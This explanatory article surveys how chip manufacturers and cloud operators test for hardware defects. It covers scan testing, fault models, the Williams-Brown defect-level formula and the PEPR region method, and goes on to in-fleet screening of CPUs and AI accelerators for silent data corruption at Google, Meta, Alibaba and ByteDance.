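In a scan test, the tester shifts a pattern of 0s and 1s into the chains, one bit per clock tick. It then lets the chip run normally for a tick or two, so that the gates calculate from the pattern and the cells capture the results. The tester shifts the results out as it shifts the next pattern in, and compares the results with the expected answers.

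A chip can be in so many states that engineers can't verify a whole design exhaustively. The tester avoids this problem because it can put any values into the cells directly, so nobody has to find a sequence of operations that produces them. But even a block of gates with 100 inputs has 2^100 possible input patterns, so engineers still have to choose which ones to test.

Software chooses the test inputs in a process called automatic test pattern generation (ATPG). For each fault on a list of possible faults, it searches for input values that make the faulty circuit give a different output from a sound one. For example, if the output wire of an AND gate always reads 0, both inputs of the gate must be 1 to reveal the fault, since otherwise 0 is the correct output. If that wire leads into an OR gate, the OR gate's other input must be 0, because a 1 there would make the output 1 with or without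 the fault.

One test pattern can check for many faults at once. In *PEPR*, Li, Nigh and colleagues used a test chip made in a 14-nanometre process. One of the chip's twelve cores had 12.4 million possible stuck-at faults, and 176 patterns detected 98.3% of them. The software took half an hour to find the patterns.

### Fault models

ATPG software needs a fault model, which is a simplified description of how a physical defect changes the circuit's behaviour. An example of such a defect is a speck of metal that joins two wires.

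The oldest and simplest fault model is the *stuck-at* fault, in which one wire permanently reads 0 or 1. Each wire has only two such faults, so the list of faults to test for stays manageable even for a large chip.

A *transition* fault makes a signal change too slowly to arrive before the next clock tick. Testing for it requires two successive values, one to set the wire and one to flip it, with the chip running at full speed between them.

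*Small-delay* faults slow a signal only slightly, and whether this causes an error depends on the path the signal takes. At 2 GHz a clock cycle lasts 500 picoseconds. A delay of 30 picoseconds makes a signal late if it normally needs 480 to reach its storage cell, but not if it needs 200. The test must therefore send the signal through the defect along a long path. There are too many paths to test them all, according to *Special Session* (Angione, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several universities, Intel and Meta.

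*Cell-aware* faults lie inside the standard groups of transistors that designers use to build a chip. For each type of group, software simulates broken and short-circuited connections and records which inputs would reveal them.

Coverage tends to fall as the circuits get bigger and the fault models more realistic. Angione and colleagues generated scan patterns for two arithmetic circuits of the kind AI workloads use. For a multiplier, 34 patterns detected every stuck-at fault. For a floating-point unit, 1,078 patterns detected 98.59% of the stuck-at faults, and 1,430 patterns detected 94.94% of the transition faults. Adding simulated random calculations raised the unit's transition-fault coverage to 96.09%, which still left 2,658 possible transition faults undetected.

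An accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units. A proof about the design of one unit covers all its copies, but each copy can have its own defect, so the tester has to check every one. It can send the same test patterns to all of them at the same time.

### Self-test, burn-in and real programs

Manufacturers also build testers into the chips. In the most common form of built-in self-test, a small circuit generates pseudo-random test patterns, and another compresses the results into a signature of 16 to 64 bits. The chip passes if its signature matches the expected one. *Defect Level vs. Yield and Fault Coverage* (Nakamura, Savir and Fujiwara, 2005) explains that a faulty chip can produce the right signature by accident, but with 16 bits the chance is only about one in 65,000.

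Random patterns can catch defects that nobody modelled, but they are poor at detecting faults that only a rare combination of inputs reveals. Mitra and colleagues also criticise the method for long test times and low coverage. The self-test circuits are made in the same factory and can also be defective. Nakamura and colleagues calculated the effect for a chip with 90% yield, 95% coverage, and test circuits that occupy 5% of its area. Assuming that defective test circuits still detect 40% of faults, the defect level would rise from 5,254 to 5,569 DPM.

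Burn-in is meant to catch chips that pass testing but would fail soon afterwards. The manufacturer runs chips at raised voltage and temperature so that weak spots fail before delivery. More stress would find more weak chips, but it would also wear out sound ones. Mitra and colleagues report that early-life failures still make up a significant part of the defective chips that get through.

Many manufacturers finish with a system-level test, in which they mount the chip on a board like the customer's and run an operating system and ordinary programs. Some chips fail only at this stage. *Exploring the Mysteries of System-Level Test* (2021) calls for a theory of why this happens, because system-level testing lacks the fault models and coverage measures that scan testing has. Peter Reichert of Teradyne, which makes test equipment, told the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering that nobody can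 work out which faults are covered when a tester starts an operating system.

Manufacturers have limited time to run all these tests. One extra minute per chip, on a million chips, occupies a tester for almost two years. Mitra and colleagues write that the industry often regards more than several minutes per chip as impractical, and system-level tests of several hours as infeasible during manufacturing. Semiconductor Engineering reports 40 to 60 minutes of system-level testing for server processors. This is hard to reconcile with the limit of several minutes unless that limit refers to the more expensive machines that apply scan patterns.

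Even an hour per chip would not allow exhaustive testing. Trying every pair of inputs to one 16-bit adder takes 4.3 seconds at a billion pairs per second, and that covers only one operation at one voltage and temperature. Machine learning has not eased this constraint much so far. According to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), researchers have used data-driven methods in factory testing mainly to cut its cost.

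### From coverage to defective chips shipped

In 1981 T. W. Williams and N. C. Brown published a formula that links the defect level to yield and fault coverage. It starts from a chip with n possible faults, each of which occurs independently with probability p. The chance that a chip has none of them is the yield, so Y = (1 − p)^n. The test detects a fraction T of the faults. A chip that passes is free of those, but it may still have any of the other n(1 − T). The chance that it has none of these either is (1 − p)^(n(1 − T)), which equals Y^(1 − T). Therefore:

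defect level = 1 − Y^(1 − T)

At a yield of 60%, 99% coverage gives a defect level of 1 − 0.6^0.01, or about 5,100 DPM. Coverage of 99.9% gives about 510 DPM, and reaching 100 DPM takes about 99.98%. Lower yields require higher coverage for the same defect level. By Tahoori's figures, 200 DPM needs 99.8% coverage at a yield of 90% and 99.992% at a yield of 10%. This matters for AI accelerators because yield drops as chips get larger, and the big GPUs are among the largest chips made.

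Tahoori compares the formula with an experiment on the Motorola 6802, an early microprocessor. About 65% of the chips passed the logic test. For a test with 96.6% coverage, the formula predicts 14,454 DPM, but the measured value was 8,471.

One reason for the difference is that defects come in clusters. A faulty chip often has several faults, so the test has several chances to reject it. *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect* (de Sousa, 2000) adapts the formula to clustering. With strong clustering, the adapted formula requires about 99.95% coverage rather than 99.98% to reach 100 DPM at a yield of 60%. De Sousa claims a tenfold relaxation of the coverage requirement, but he compares chips with the same average number of faults, and clustered chips then have a higher yield.

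The derivation also assumes that every fault is equally likely, but two long wires that run side by side are more likely to touch than two short ones. *Defect level evaluation in an IC design environment* (de Sousa, Gonçalves and colleagues, 1996), which Williams co-wrote, therefore weights each fault by its likelihood, estimated from the chip's layout.

The biggest problem is that T in the formula is the share of real faults that the test detects, while manufacturers know only the share of modeled faults it detects. With 100% coverage the formula gives a defect level of zero, but De Sousa points out that a test with 100% stuck-at coverage can still miss other faults.

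#### Chips with disabled units

Accelerator makers often sell chips with some parts switched off. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has 144 multiprocessors, for example, but ships with 132 enabled, so a chip with a few defective ones can still be sold. This makes the factory's commercial yield, the share of chips it can sell, much higher than the share of chips with no defects.

Using the commercial yield in the formula gives a defect level that is far too low. Suppose that 60% of such chips are perfect, that all faults lie in the 144 blocks, and that the spare blocks let the factory sell 99% of its output. With 99% coverage, a yield of 0.99 gives about 100 DPM. But switching off a block removes only the faults that the test found, and the 132 blocks still in use are as likely as before to have faults that it missed. The right yield for the formula is the chance that 132 blocks have no fault, which is 0.6^(132/144),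 or about 63%. The defect level is then about 4,700 DPM.

Defects cluster, which makes this somewhat worse. A chip with one known defect is more likely than others to have an undiscovered one, and a manufacturer that disables faulty units can sell that chip instead of throwing it away.

### Why a defective chip can pass

**The fault is logically redundant.** For some faults, no input makes the faulty circuit give a different answer, so more testing can't reveal them. ATPG software can often prove that a fault is of this kind, and the fault then drops out of the coverage calculation. MCADCafe's *Fault Simulation*, a textbook chapter, defines coverage as detected faults divided by detectable ones. A redundant fault does no harm on its own, but it can matter when the redundancy is there for protection. If a circuit takes a majority vote of three copies, a fault in one copy never shows in the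 output, but a second fault may then produce a wrong answer. Designers have to give the tester a way to read each copy separately.

**Some defects don't match the fault model.** For example, three wires may interact, or a damaged transistor may give a wrong value only for certain values on neighbouring wires. More patterns from the same model may catch such a defect, but only by luck. Tests based on a better or broader model help. Chakraborty's *A MATLAB-Based Technique for Defect Level Estimation* found from factory data that moderately high coverage of several models may let fewer defective chips through than high coverage of a single one.

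**Some defects appear only at certain voltages, frequencies or temperatures.** A chip with such a *marginal defect*, which Intel engineers described in 2014, fails at some settings within its permitted range and works at others. The design of recent transistors helps to explain these defects. Each transistor has several thin fins that carry current. Janusz Rajski of Siemens EDA told Semiconductor Engineering that one defective fin may only change how the transistor performs, whereas a defect in an older, flat transistor was more likely to cause an obvious failure. Adam Cron of the design-software company Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* that faulty connections between layers might show up in the cold and unwanted electrical resistance in the heat.

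More testing would help here in principle, because the defect is present and the right settings expose it. But five voltages, five frequencies and five temperatures make 125 combinations, and a full test at each would take 125 times as long. The Intel engineers called testing the whole range with comprehensive patterns "an intractable problem" in time and cost.

**Some defects cause errors only after a particular sequence of operations.** A broken wire may hold charge from an earlier operation, so its value depends on what the chip did before. Heavy activity elsewhere on the chip may also briefly lower the voltage. A scan test can miss both effects because it runs for only a clock tick or two at a time, often from a state that never occurs in normal operation. Programs that run longer are more likely to produce the conditions that expose the defect. More testing therefore helps, but nobody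 can say how much is enough because the number of possible sequences has no limit.

Some defects don't exist yet when a chip is tested, so more testing that day won't find a fault that develops from a weak spot only after weeks of use. Burn-in can speed up some of these failures, and in-service tests can find others later. Nitza Basoco of Teradyne describes an intermediate case in Semiconductor Engineering's *Identifying Sources Of Silent Data Corruption*. In this case, a circuit barely passes when new and becomes faulty under some combination of signals and operating conditions.

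Whether one of these defects causes a silent error depends mainly on where on the chip it lies. David Lerner of Intel told Semiconductor Engineering that the defects behind silent errors are generally no different from those behind errors that the hardware detects.

### Detection by luck

For decades the stuck-at model worked well in practice, although few defects behave like a wire fixed at 0 or 1. The MCADCafe chapter says engineers are "not quite sure why this model works so well". It probably works because a stuck-at test sets a wire to a known value and carries that value to a storage cell, which also reveals many other defects in the same place. Test engineers call this fortuitous detection.

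Many defects do not behave like the faults that engineers use to model them. In *Faulty Function Extraction for Defective Circuits* (2024), Nigh, Purdy and colleagues studied 989 chips that had failed scan tests, all from the 14-nanometre test chip that Li and colleagues used. For each one, they simulated the modelled faults at the defect's location and compared the results with the errors the tester had recorded. In 99.4% of cases no stuck-at fault reproduced the errors, and in 95.7% no cell-aware fault did. Earlier studies put the share of defects that did not behave like stuck-at faults at 20% in 1990, 63% in 2001 and 80% in 2008. Different companies measured these shares on different products, so they show only a rough trend.

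Mitra and colleagues draw on this work in their criticism of factory testing. They estimate that the models leave more than 90% of detections unexplained even for the defects that are easiest to model, which change a circuit's logic regardless of timing and earlier inputs. A manufacturer that reports 98% coverage has therefore measured how well its test patterns cover a list of mostly imaginary faults. It can't use that number in the Williams-Brown formula to learn how many defective chips it ships.

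They also object to cell-aware models, which need data on the electrical resistance of typical breaks and short circuits. These data are hard to get and may be incomplete, and the models usually leave out defects between the cells. ATPG software seldom takes account of voltage, although the slowest path through a gate can change with it. Manufacturers can't easily measure how many defects their tests miss. A second, different test would give an estimate, but Mitra and colleagues have seen cases in which the vendor and the cloud operator used tests too similar to provide one.

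### Can scan tests find these defects at all?

Specialists disagree about whether scan tests can detect silent errors. Angione and colleagues write that conventional methods, including scan tests, can't, and that scan patterns use the circuits in ways that normal programs don't. Mitra and colleagues reply that there is little evidence for this. In their view, scan tests miss defective chips because manufacturers run them with the wrong patterns and at the wrong voltages, frequencies and temperatures.

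Some of the evidence supports them. In the experiment by Angione and colleagues, the scan patterns missed 28 transition faults in the multiplier, which the researchers think another run of the ATPG software could detect. Further runs might also work for the floating-point unit but would need many more patterns. Semiconductor Engineering reports, from an unnamed industry source, that engineers took 5-nanometre chips returned by a data centre and ran the factory's own tests on them over a range of temperatures, voltages and clock speeds. The vast majority failed at particular settings. This is only one anonymous account, but it suggests that the factory missed the defects more because of its test settings than its patterns.

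Mitra is not neutral, since he helped develop both an improved form of scan testing and a method for running scan tests in the field. A lack of evidence against scan tests also doesn't prove that they would work. Mitra and colleagues accept this and call for new experiments, using special test chips small enough to test exhaustively. They argue that earlier industrial experiments often relied on weak system-level tests to decide which chips were defective, and so underestimated how many defective chips the scan tests had missed.

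### Testing every small region

The improved method is pseudo-exhaustive physically-aware region testing (PEPR), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022. It assumes nothing about how a defect behaves except that it affects only a small area. Software moves an imaginary box, 125 nanometres wide and long and three layers high, over the chip's layout in steps of 50 nanometres. At each position, the wires and gates inside the box form a tiny circuit with a few inputs and outputs. The scan patterns then apply every possible combination of inputs to each of these circuits. Three inputs have only eight combinations, so each region can be tested completely even though the whole chip cannot. The boxes overlap, so a defect on the edge of one falls inside another.

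The test chip had 18.7 million gates and over 12 billion boxes, which the software reduced to 1.3 billion by removing duplicates. For a single core, PEPR needed 523,863 patterns, about 3,000 times as many as the stuck-at test, and 9,569 hours of computing instead of half an hour. Li and colleagues had to split the work into 183 runs, which produced many unnecessary patterns. They estimated that about 192,000 would be enough. The software proved that 29% to 42% of the faults were redundant, depending on the layer, and left 4% to 8% undecided. Mitra and colleagues later estimated that 10 to 100 times as many patterns as usual would be needed.

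Li and colleagues checked the method on the test records of 32,723 failing chips. The regions accounted for all but 47 of the failures. In four of these, the defect joined two wires that were up to 184 nanometres apart, too far apart to fit in the box. After adjusting the size of the box and a few other settings, they could account for every failure. Stuck-at faults matched only 4.8% to 18.7% of the failures, depending on how strict the comparison was.

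The perfect score depends on a generous criterion, which counted a region as an explanation if the patterns that the chip failed were among those that could reveal some error there. Nigh and colleagues later applied a stricter test, looking for a specific change in the region's logic that would reproduce the recorded errors exactly. They found one for 43% of the chips with small regions, and for 97.7% when they enlarged the regions and included neighbouring gates. *Region-based Characterization of Defective Logic Circuits* (2025) describes using this approach to diagnose defects that the usual fault models don't capture, which could help manufacturers learn why particular chips passed.

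A more serious weakness is that every chip in both studies had already failed an ordinary scan test. The results show that PEPR would catch those chips by design rather than by luck, but not how many chips it would catch that ordinary tests miss. Li and colleagues were still preparing an experiment to measure that.

PEPR also covers only defects that don't depend on timing or on earlier inputs. It would miss a transistor that is slightly too slow at low voltage, though Mitra and colleagues want to extend it to such cases. More patterns also take longer to apply. A factory that can spend only minutes on each chip has little time for even ten times as many patterns, but a cloud operator can run long tests on idle machines.

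## Screening processors once they are in the data centre

Cloud operators began testing processors in service because they kept finding wrong results that no software bug explained. *Cores that don't count* (Peter Hochschild, Rama Govindaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Google in which a large data-analysis pipeline started to produce corrupt output. After a small, correct change, a shared library made heavier use of instructions that programs seldom need. A small group of servers gave wrong results on those instructions and reported no error. The team found a few defective cores per several thousand machines, and Google had by then spent many engineer-decades on the problem.

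The damage included a storage system losing data that was still in use and a core making a consistent mistake in AES, a standard encryption method. That core could decrypt its own output correctly, but decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish.

Meta's best-known case, from the same year, involved missing rows in a database. A program that unpacked compressed files calculated each file's size and skipped any file of size zero. On core 59 of one CPU, the whole-number part of 1.1^53 came out as 0 instead of 156, although 1.1^52 correctly gave 142. The program therefore skipped some non-empty files. David Rosenthal, who quotes the key passages of both companies' reports in *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), calls the debugging a nightmare. The server's logs showed no errors, and the engineers had to reduce 430,000 lines of code that reproduced the fault to 60 lines.

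### How many processors are defective

Neither company published an exact rate. The first detailed count came from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud operator. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested more than a million CPUs in 28 data centres over 32 months, using 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer. They found that 361 CPUs per million silently corrupted results. All nine chip designs in the fleet had defective copies, at rates from 8 to 929 per million, and newer designs were no better than older ones.

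Alibaba's figure is probably too low. The researchers counted a CPU only if the manufacturer confirmed the fault, and manufacturers often can't reproduce errors that appear in a data centre. The test programs also missed some faulty CPUs that Alibaba had found by other means. Those CPUs failed only when several threads of a program competed for the same data in complicated ways.

Google's 2025 figures are higher. Mitra and colleagues estimate that 5,000 defective parts per million (DPM) pass the factory tests, counting every kind of manufacturing defect. Many of these defects cause crashes or trigger the hardware's own error detectors, but about 1,000 DPM, or one defective chip in five, produce silent errors. Across 11 server platforms, the rate of chips with silent errors ranged from 318 to 1,857 DPM. The platforms span four generations and manufacturing processes from 22 to 5 nanometres,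 and the rate has not clearly improved over time, although manufacturers test the recent generations more.

Mitra and colleagues call the platform figures a lower bound because Google looked for silent errors in only some of the chips it replaced, and the tests it used are not thorough. Several times a set of tests seemed complete because it was finding fewer and fewer defective chips, but further testing then found many more. The newest platforms have also had less time to develop faults, and the tests for some platforms are less mature.

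The estimate of 5,000 DPM could be too low, because it misses defective chips that nobody has noticed. It could also be too high, because it counts replaced chips, most of which were never fully diagnosed. When a machine with several chips fails, engineers may remove sound chips along with the defective one.

Defective chips also differ greatly in how often they make mistakes. Google ran many different tests on CPUs known to cause silent errors, and the median CPU gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about one every 51 days of continuous testing. Google measured a similar rate for defective AI accelerators during training.

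Wang and colleagues found much more frequent errors at Alibaba. When they reran tests that a faulty CPU had already failed, errors occurred more than once a minute in half of the CPU-test pairs, and about once every 100 minutes in the pairs with the rarest errors. The two results probably differ because Google's figure includes many tests that never triggered the fault. A defective chip can therefore run most programs correctly for weeks but fail every few seconds on one.

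### Where the defective machines came to light

Mitra and colleagues list how Google found each defective machine of one server platform that it uses in large numbers. Each row counts only machines that the methods above it had missed.

| How Google found the defect | Machines per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests after installation, before the machine did any work | 479 | 12% |
| Tests in service, in idle cycles or with the machine offline | 1,099 | 29% |
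| Analysis of crashes and other suspicious events | 1,886 | 49% |
| Checks inside important software | 393 | 10% |

Tests found only about four in ten of these machines. Google noticed the others because something had gone wrong, such as a crash, a hang or a failed check inside a program. The 12% figure understates the value of early testing, though, because it leaves out the tests Google runs on assembled machines before installing them.

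Alibaba, by contrast, found 90% of its faulty CPUs before they went into production, most of them in a final round of tests after engineers had reinstalled each machine's software for its future job. Part of the difference comes from what each company counted. Alibaba's total includes only CPUs that failed a scheduled test, not those found through crashes or users' complaints. Leaving out the last two rows of Google's table, which cover such cases, would raise the share found before service from 12% to 30%. Google's missing early tests may explain some of the remaining gap, and Alibaba's tests before production may also have been more thorough.

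#### What the manufacturers found

Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for analysis. It picks cases that it and the manufacturer expect to learn from, so the results don't describe a typical defective chip. The manufacturer found nothing wrong with 36% of the returned chips, and 29% failed tests they had earlier passed. Another 18% had a defect that existing tests missed, and the manufacturer then developed a new test for it. In 10%, the manufacturer knew that its tests had a gap but had not managed to close it. The remaining 7% were damaged on the way to the manufacturer's laboratory.

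Because only a selected tenth or less of the chips were returned to manufacturers, fewer than 2% of defective chips led to a new test. This helps explain why factory testing has improved so slowly. The 36% figure is also weak evidence about whether those chips were sound. For technical and legal reasons, manufacturers often can't run a customer's complete programs. Instead, they repeat their factory tests over a wider range of voltages and temperatures, and a chip that passed those tests once often passes them again.

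### Testing idle machines and busy ones

Defects are easiest to deal with before a machine enters service, because no customer's work is at risk and nobody has to move programs to another machine. But a chip that passes these early tests may fail later. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes a processor at Meta that failed after six months of running the same test calculation every day.

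Meta therefore tests its machines throughout their service with two tools. Fleetscanner tests a machine when it has stopped work for another reason, such as a repair or a software upgrade, and its tests take about a minute each on average. Ripple runs tests alongside live programs. These tests last at most a few hundred milliseconds, and Ripple adjusts them to each program so that they barely slow it down. Ripple runs about 2.5 billion tests a month, which take about 100 million seconds in total, or less than two minutes a month for each of Meta's millions of machines.

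Dixit and colleagues compared the tools on a large group of defects in one family of CPUs. Both tools could find 70% of the faulty machines detected, but Ripple needed about 15 days and Fleetscanner about six months. Another 23% failed only in Fleetscanner's longer tests. The remaining 7% failed only under Ripple, apparently because rapid switching between the tests and live work triggered the defect. A blog post by Meta attributes all of the last 30% to the slower tests, but its table gives the split of 23% and 7%.

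These percentages exclude machines that neither tool caught, and the split varies with the type of defect, but they still support using both methods. Ripple is especially useful after engineers discover a new kind of defect, because it can test the whole fleet for it within a couple of weeks.

The interval between tests determines how long a new fault can do damage. In 2022 Meta tested each machine offline about once every 180 days. If faults can appear at any time and the next test always catches them, a fault goes undetected for 90 days on average. Meta has since shortened the interval to between 45 and 60 days, which would reduce the average to less than a month. In practice faults go undetected for longer, since many defective processors pass several tests before they fail one.

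### Learning from crashes

A chip that corrupts data silently often causes crashes as well, and crashes leave records. Google's engineers look for operating system kernel crashes concentrated on one core. They might suspect a CPU if, within 30 days, its machine has had at least five kernel crashes in at least three different functions, with at least 80% of its crashes on a single core. A software bug would usually crash the same function repeatedly, on whichever core happened to run it, whereas a defect usually sits in one core and can disturb any function that runs there.

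Google then tests the suspect processors extensively. According to Mitra and colleagues, more than 70% of them produced silent errors and fewer than 10% did not. The engineers couldn't classify the rest without closer investigation. This is a high hit rate for a rule that needs no test time until it flags a processor.

The rule can't find a core that corrupts data without ever crashing the system, and it will probably miss many defects that affect a whole chip. About half of Alibaba's faulty CPUs had errors on every core. Google had earlier described chips with several bad cores as rare, but Wang and colleagues suspect that their tests are better at finding faults in the communication between cores.

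Meta's Hardware Sentinel uses a similar idea but also analyses exceptions in applications. Meta says that it outperforms testing-based methods by 41%. Like Google's rule, it can detect a defective chip only after programs malfunction, so it limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

### Scan tests in service

Most tests in data centres are ordinary programs. Scan tests have coverage that engineers can measure, but they normally need a factory tester. CASP, a method that Mitra and others at Stanford introduced in 2008, lets a chip run scan tests on its own. Flash memory outside the chip stores compressed test patterns and the expected answers. Extra circuits fetch the patterns over the chip's fast data links and apply them to one part of the chip, such as a core, through its scan chains. The operating system moves work elsewhere during the test, so users notice no interruption. Mitra and colleagues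 report 1% more chip area, 1% more power and a 3% loss of performance while tests run beside live work.

Several companies now sell or use versions of this method. Amazon has Deterministic In-Fleet Scan Test, Intel has In-Field Scan, and NVIDIA has In-System Test, which it described in 2019 for its Drive car computers. Mitra and colleagues don't say how many defective chips any of these tests has found.

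A server can run scan tests for hours over its life, longer than a factory can test each chip, and the operator can replace the stored patterns when it learns of a new defect. Repeating the factory patterns should catch some early-life failures, because those chips fail tests that they once passed. Mitra and colleagues say this won't be enough for defects that were present from the start but missed by the factory. For those, they want to use the far larger sets of patterns that PEPR, the region-based method, produces.

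Setting test conditions is harder in a data centre than in a factory. Without an external tester, the chip's own circuits have to change its voltage and clock speed, and controlling its temperature is harder still. Stressing one part of a chip may also disturb live work in a neighbouring part, and that work may change the test conditions. Scan chains also raise a security concern, because they give access to values inside a working chip.

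### Why the same test passes one day and fails the next

A defective chip often fails only under certain conditions, such as high temperature, which operators can measure. Alibaba's researchers examined 27 faulty CPUs in detail and found that the error rate rose exponentially with temperature on six of them. One CPU failed a particular test only above 59 °C, which is well within its permitted range, and days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors. Another failed a test only when a more demanding one had just heated the chip. A third produced errors less often after the test software was updated, because the new version was more efficient and generated less heat.

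Wang and colleagues therefore designed Farron, a system that tests for frequent errors and tries to prevent rare ones by slowing down work when a CPU gets too hot. It gives more time to the tests that have found faults before. In one group of tens of thousands of CPUs, 560 of the 633 test programs had found nothing. This is weak evidence that they are useless, because at Alibaba's average fault rate such a group contains at most a few dozen faulty CPUs, and the next faulty CPU may have a fault that only one of those 560 programs would detect.

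In *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*, Wang and Zhang describe the available methods as still inadequate and argue that existing strategies are inefficient, partly because they rest on assumptions that don't match how data centres operate.

#### Running every instruction twice

ITHICA, the 2026 system by Vavelidou and colleagues at Stanford and Google, is based on this dependence on circumstances. An instruction's execution context is the entire electrical and logical state inside the chip when the instruction runs. Like A-QED in design verification, ITHICA checks whether equal inputs give different outputs. A defective chip often produces such mismatches because the context has changed between two runs of the same instruction.

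A permanent hardware fault can produce wrong results only some of the time. In one simulated processor, a control signal is always on, so it tells an instruction that its first input is ready even when it is not. A short program loads a number from memory and multiplies it twice by the same second number. The first multiplication starts before the load has finished and uses zero in place of the loaded number, so its result is wrong. By the time the second one runs, the number has arrived, and the result is correct.

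Ordinary tests need some other way to know the right answer. Some undo a calculation and check that they get back the original input, such as by encrypting a text and then decrypting it. Google's core with the AES fault would pass such a test. Others compare results between cores, or with an answer calculated earlier on a healthy machine. Few real programs allow such checks, because most have no single final output or behave slightly differently on each run. ITHICA avoids this problem by adding a second copy of most instructions when a program is compiled and comparing the results when it runs, so almost any program can serve as a test. It can also remove data from the caches between the two reads of a value, which forces the second read to go to main memory. One of the servers failed only in this version of the test.

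The researchers tried ITHICA on more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspect because of customers' complaints, failed tests or crashes. They also set aside 20 servers with confirmed defects and tested each for over 2,000 hours. Their baseline was cpu-check, a set of test programs that Google has published. ITHICA's checks inside those programs found 89 defective servers, 39% more than the 64 that the programs' own checks found. Of the 95 servers that either kind of check caught, 31 failed only ITHICA's and six failed only the original ones. ITHICA found another 11 defective servers using copies of common data-centre programs that have no built-in checks, for a total of 100.

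The 39% is a gain over one published set of tests, not over everything Google runs. The servers are also a biased sample because existing methods had flagged them as suspect, so defects that those methods can't detect are probably under-represented. The researchers think this may explain why arithmetic checks found the most defective servers, since many standard tests concentrate on arithmetic. The result doesn't show that 2,900 of the suspect servers were healthy. Most got only 20 to 100 hours of testing per type of test, and a server could have a defect that none of these programs triggered.

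#### Short tests and long programs

The researchers tried to reproduce the errors on 14 of the servers with confirmed defects using much less code. They took each failing instruction out of its program and ran it repeatedly for 100 hours on every core, including with the exact inputs that had produced errors. Only one server, which had a fault in a high-precision multiplication, failed again. A second server failed when the test also included the few instructions around the failing one. For the other 12, the researchers needed the whole program to reproduce the errors.

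This makes it harder for operators to screen processors quickly using a list of known failures. It also helps explain the results of SiliFuzz, Google's system of short generated programs. On servers that ran all the tests, SiliFuzz found 42 defective ones, while the cpu-check programs with ITHICA's checks found 71. The defective servers that SiliFuzz found failed in about 41% of one-hour runs, almost the same as ITHICA's 42%. Short tests therefore seem to work well for the defects they can detect, but they detect fewer defects overall.

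Vavelidou and colleagues dispute two earlier conclusions. One came from Alibaba's researchers, who found that failing tests used the defective instruction several orders of magnitude more often than passing tests. In ITHICA's records, the test that found the defect was not the one that ran the failing instruction most often in 13 of 22 cases. Heavy use may still raise the chance of an error, since the test that found the defect did run the instruction most often in the other nine cases, but an operator can't rely on it to identify the faulty instruction.

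The other dispute is with SEVI, a 2026 study by Mei, Varshini and colleagues of vector instructions, which perform the same operation on several numbers at once. According to Vavelidou and colleagues, SEVI started from more than 2,500 suspect servers and analysed 18 in detail. It attributed the errors to the circuits that multiply vectors, and found that the instruction, its inputs and the temperature determined when they appeared. But SEVI tested only vector instructions. In the ITHICA experiments, 46 servers made errors in vector instructions, and 31 of those also made errors in other kinds. On one server, the only standard test that failed was a vector test, but ITHICA's checks within that test also found wrong results from ordinary instructions. The cause could be a circuit that several kinds of instruction share, or a defect next to the circuits that seem to be at fault.

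This matters because a designer who adds checks only to the vector multipliers may miss the real fault. The evidence against SEVI is not conclusive, since its servers could have had different defects from those in the ITHICA study. Vavelidou and colleagues also accept that their method shows which instructions gave wrong results, but not which circuits caused them.

*PinDrop* (Deutsch, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers of errors in a large fleet, also recommends continuous testing with many different, complex programs. ITHICA can supply such programs, but its checks slow them down. Checking every arithmetic instruction makes a program take 2.2 times as long on average. Comparing results only after every eighth instruction reduces this to about 1.6 times, and still caught every closely studied server that had failed more than once with full checking. The researchers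 suggest that lighter versions could eventually run beside live work, but they have not yet tested this.

Even long and varied test programs miss some defects. All 20 servers that the researchers set aside had previously failed at least one test from Google or the CPU's manufacturer, but six of them passed every test in the experiment, both with ITHICA's checks and with the tests' original checks.

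## Finding defective GPUs and TPUs in a training cluster

Google wrote in *Gemini* (2023) that it expected silent data corruption (SDC) to affect the training of its largest model, on a large fleet of TPUs, every week or two. Meta had a similar experience training on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Meta attributed six of them to SDC, an average of one every nine days.

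Meta's newest figures are higher. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical errors, including silent corruption, caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. If each server had eight GPUs, the job's overall interruption rate implies that these 37 happened over about ten weeks, or one every two days. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, so each defective server interrupted the job about five times on average. The investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had jumped by more than ten million.

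*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that checks calculations during training. Over 35 million GPU-hours it detected 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. Some of the others might have done so later if engineers had left the GPUs in service, but a company that counts only training interruptions probably misses most of its incidents.

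Google has also measured how often defective accelerators make mistakes. Mitra and colleagues ran checks during 1% of the running time of thousands of training jobs. Known defective accelerators produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion checked hours, or about one per 1,100 hours. Meta warns that accelerators may be less reliable than CPUs because they are more complex and provide less diagnostic data. If one device in a thousand is defective, as Meta estimates, a job on 10,000 accelerators includes about ten defective ones. If each made errors at Google's median rate, the job would get a wrong result every four or five days, roughly consistent with what the developers report.

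### ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs

The most detailed study of defective accelerators is by Zheng and colleagues, who examined 23 GPUs with confirmed faults from ByteDance's clusters. Thirteen had caused problems in live training jobs, and the other ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads.

Many of the faults looked like software bugs. In one case, a defective GPU corrupted a calculation that determined how much data to send to each part of a model. The program crashed a few lines later with an error about mismatched array sizes, although the code there was correct. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same saved state. In six of them, the loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) suddenly jumped, each time at a different step. Engineers usually suspect their code first and often spend days or weeks on it before they consider the hardware.

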